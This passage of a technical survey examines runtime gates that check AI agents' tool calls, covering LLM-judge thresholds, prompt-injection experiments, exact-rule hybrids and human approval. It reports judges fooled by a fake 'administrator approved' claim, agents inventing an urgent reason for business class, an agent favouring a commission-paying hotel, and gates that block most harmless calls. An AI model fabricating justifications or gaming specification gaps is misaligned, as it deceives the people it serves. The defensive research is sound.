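Modeling helps less when the combined harm depends on meaning. Suppose that over a month an agent tells a stranger a colleague's working days, the time of an evening class and the name of a street. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they reveal when a house is empty. The gate can record everything the agent has disclosed, but someone still has to judge which combinations are dangerous. If the stranger gets one of the facts from another company's agent, the gate's record is also incomplete.

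### Effects outside the model

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that reads email, posts on a social network and places orders with a broker. The gate's records cover the messages sent, the posts published, the latest price quotes and the money committed. Suppose the agent wrongly posts that a company is insolvent, and the company's shares fall. The records of the agent's actions show only one more post. The developer could add the effect on the share price to the model, but would then have to describe how readers respond to posts.

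Ciliberto and colleagues state two requirements that connect the records to the world. Fidelity means that the recorded state stays a valid description of the world. Adequacy means that any world described by a permitted state is safe. If ρ(w, s) means that state s is a valid description of world w, and C is the condition that the gate enforces, adequacy is

for every w and s: if ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w).

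Once someone has defined ρ, C and Safe, a program can check a proof of this implication. Careful definitions also help with fidelity. For example, "the hotel confirmed the booking on Monday" remains true if the hotel cancels on Tuesday, but "the room is booked" does not. Developers can add effects to the model as they discover them, but no proof about the model can show that it covers every effect in the world.

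### Outcomes nobody thought to forbid

A gate with accurate records of everything relevant can still permit a harmful outcome that no rule excludes. For example, the travel contract requires a booking for each night, but the bookings don't have to be at the same hotel. An agent could move the family to a new hotel every night and still collect the fee, as long as each hotel had a rating of at least 7. Even a few such gaps matter, because an agent looking for the cheapest or easiest way to satisfy the clauses is likely to find them.

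*ToolGuardian* (2026), which writes its security rules in a logic language, describes them as an executable specification, not as proof that the policy is complete. It recommends having other people write test scenarios and using mutation tests, which add errors to the rules to see whether the tests catch them. These can find omissions one at a time, but as with the list of losses, nobody can show that none remain. People outside an agreement are especially easy to leave out. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforceable commitments could make threats more credible or help parties coordinate at others' expense, even if every clause is satisfied.

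### A language model as judge

Developers usually handle conditions about meaning by having a language model score how likely each proposed call is to break a policy. The gate blocks any call that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks. Reducing both requires a better judge or more information.

Ray had 23 judges score 97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. In random pairs of one attacker's goal and one user request, the judges scored the attacker's goal higher 66 to 86 percent of the time, counting each tie as half. Guessing would give 50 percent.

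To set a threshold for a target miss rate, Ray sorted the scores of n known violations from lowest to highest and used the score at position k, where

k = (n + 1) × target miss rate, rounded down.

If future violations resemble the known ones, the expected miss rate is then at most the target. Ray set each threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half, so n was 17 or 18. For a target of 5 percent, k is 0.9 or 0.95, which rounds down to 0. There is no score at position 0, so the gate had to block everything, however good its judge was. The cause was the small sample, and 19 known violations would have been enough to set a threshold.

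For a target of 10 percent, k is 1, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known violation. With Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the gate missed 1.0 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions. Longer tasks require more data. To keep the chance of any miss below 5 percent over ten calls, the simplest method sets a target of 0.5 percent per call, which requires at least 199 known violations.

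An attacker can also make future violations differ from the known ones. Adding a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action raised the rate of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

The judges received the instructions without context, which made the task harder because an instruction such as "Send 50 euros to this account" may come from a user or an attacker. In another test, Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical calls and text, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher risk score in 15 pairs and the same score in the other 108. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored it higher in 116 pairs. Information about provenance can therefore help some judges. If provenance alone is enough to decide whether to allow a call, an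 exact rule such as FORGE's can make the decision without a judge.

### Why offline tests do not settle live performance

Ray also placed judges between a small agent and its tools and ran 949 episodes with each judge. Every episode combined a user's task with an injected instruction.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
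| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The second gate stopped most attacks, but only by refusing most calls. In the 560 episodes of office work, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The second gate still blocked 85 percent of calls there and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The lighter gate's effect on attacks is within the margin of error. The agent and both judges were small, older models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current judges would do.

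A developer can't predict such results from a judge's error rates on recorded calls, because a refusal changes what the agent proposes next. Ray's proof compares two systems that behave identically until a gate blocks a call. After a block, the first system ends safely, but the second may propose a new violation, so preventing all harm takes more blocking in the second. Recordings made without a gate contain no refusals, so a developer can't use them to tell the two systems apart.

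Ray then reran 389 of the episodes with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 only when it was present. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Blocking one action can lead the agent into a different attack, but some of these differences are probably random, since even without a gate the number of successful attacks in these episodes fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second.

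### Which rules need a judge

Someone first has to decide which conditions to send to a judge. Rhodes tested whether language models can do this by asking four of them to sort 832 conditions into those a fixed procedure can check and those that need judgment.

Agreement between the models was almost perfect on clear cases. On conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, a US financial regulator, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o classified only 1 percent of the judgment conditions in these texts as checkable, the lowest share of any model, but its share was the highest on the rules of a deployed AI agent, at 71 percent. Those rules name fields such as "customer_consent_logged", so they sound mechanical even when they require judgment.

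The agent's rules included only 24 judgment conditions, and a language model supplied the reference answers, so the percentages are rough. But agreement was also low on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted.

If a condition that needs judgment goes to code, the code approves calls that no judge or person ever assesses. Rhodes therefore keeps only the conditions that all four models classify as checkable. Those classifications were correct 83 percent of the time on the agent's rules. A program then tests that the code for each condition reads only fields the agent can't change, and that its answer responds to changes in those fields but not to rewording of the record. These tests reject most of the remaining errors, but also some conditions that code could have checked.

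### Labels with exact rules

MENTOR, the gate by Anand and colleagues, has a language model assign a few fixed labels and leaves the decision to exact rules. In their main example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The company's manual allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR's labeler reads the request before the agent's first call and records it as

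request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)

The gate then refuses a business-class booking, whatever reason the agent gives later. It labels free-text tool results in the same way. For example, it marks the distance between the cities as at least 500 kilometers, because the manual forbids shorter flights. A label can still be wrong, but it is always one that the developer has defined. The label for urgency records only whether the user gave an urgent reason, so it doesn't protect the company from a user who exaggerates.

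With MENTOR, the share of banking tasks that Llama 3.1 completed on all five attempts rose from 0 to 76 percent. For the stronger Qwen3.6, it rose from 82 to 90 percent. Small open models were poor at labeling until Anand and colleagues trained one to do it.

Other hybrids differ in how much harm a mistaken judge can do. If a user asks Sapien's agent to summarize a file and email the summary to Alice, exact rules fix the file and the recipient, and a judge checks that the email matches the file. An attacker who fools the judge can change the text, but the email still goes only to Alice. In *Kairos* (2026), exact rules allow some effects, refuse others and defer the uncertain ones to a person, another policy engine or a model. A mistaken decision can therefore release a harmful effect only if the rules deferred it. In *VEPA* (2026), the exact rules grew to cover 80 to 89 percent of events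 by the end of testing, and a language model decided the rest.

### An expert whose verdict counts

The expert that rates hotels in the travel contract stands in for an exact rule that the parties can't write. It is a fixed model with a fixed prompt "whose verdict counts as the truth". In one session, the agent aims to book the Hotel Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The expert rates the hotel 5, below the required 7. When the agent requests a better rating, it gets the recorded 5 again.

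Recording the verdict matters because a model's answers can vary. If the expert wrongly approved a bad hotel one time in ten, independently each time, an agent with ten attempts would get an approval with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

Appointing the expert settles what the contract requires, but the expert's verdict can still fail to match what the family wants. For example, a hotel could write its description to get a favorable verdict from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and adversarial examples, and fixing in advance what evidence it receives. An expert also has authority only over the people who agreed to it. The family and the agency can decide between themselves what counts as a suitable hotel for their trip, but not whether an email invades Bob's privacy.

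### No agreement foresees every case

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying what an AI system should do to writing a contract for a person. As *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) restates the argument, the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which would specify the right behavior in every possible situation. But contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", and they work because an external structure, such as laws and social norms, fills the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can connect incomplete instructions with this structure, as people do.

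A list of forbidden states doesn't have to specify the right action in every situation, as a complete contract does. A limit of 500 euros, for example, still applies in situations its author never imagined. The argument therefore counts only against the claim that the list covers all harm. A gate is also less able than a court to fill the gaps, because it has to decide before an action is taken, while a court can judge the action after seeing its consequences.

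Developers can accept that the list is incomplete and try to limit the damage by refusing unfamiliar calls, keeping actions reversible or asking a person.

### Refusing by default

Refusing every call that no rule permits stops unforeseen kinds of calls, but not unforeseen harm from permitted ones, such as the email to Bob. Refusals disrupt the agent less when it has another way to do its job. Sapien refuses calls this way, and on the longer tasks its agents recovered from 84 percent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, it refused only 54 calls in 388 runs, but the agent went on to make a permitted call after just 17 of those refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals blocked the change the user had asked for, such as an updated payment, so the agent had no alternative.

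A refusal can also cause harm. If an agent has to cancel a hotel booking by midnight to avoid a charge, and the gate refuses the call because no rule covers cancellations, the user has to pay for the room.

### Keeping actions reversible

If an action is reversible, people can undo its harm without having foreseen it, as long as they notice it in time. They can restore a deleted file from a tested backup or cancel an email still in an outbox, but they can't undo a leak. Reversibility also does little against slow harm, such as the month of emails to a stranger, if nobody notices a problem until the end.

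Deciding whether an action is reversible also requires an effect model. Moving Bob's meeting back to its old time restores the calendar, but not the train ticket Bob has since canceled. This reply can therefore also fail when the model omits an effect. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an automatic remedy, such as a refund, needs the same analysis as any other tool. *Kairos* defers an uncertain effect until someone has decided, which avoids having to undo it, but an agent that needs the result has to wait.

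### Asking a person

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take alone. At the boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the decision to someone else or do nothing. If the agent can only estimate whether an action is authorized, more severe actions require a higher probability of authorization.

Asking the user works well for the two Bobs, since the user knows which one they meant. It works less well when the user lacks relevant facts, as when someone approves deleting a folder and may not know that a junction inside it leads to other files. Approval fatigue is also a reason to ask rarely. Tiffany and colleagues return refusals to the agent so that the burden of enforcement doesn't shift to the user, but they suggest a separate confirmation step for actions such as large transfers.

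If the gate triggers questions about only a few calls, those have to be the right calls. Rhodes's results are a problem here because a condition wrongly classified as checkable never triggers a question. An outcome nobody thought of doesn't trigger one either, unless the call that causes it looks suspicious for another reason.

An attacker may also influence the answer. In *Kairos*, whoever decides on a deferred effect sees the untrusted text behind it, which an attacker can write to be persuasive. Since the decision can't override a refusal by the rules, a developer can write rules that refuse the worst effects and defer only those where a wrong answer would be tolerable.
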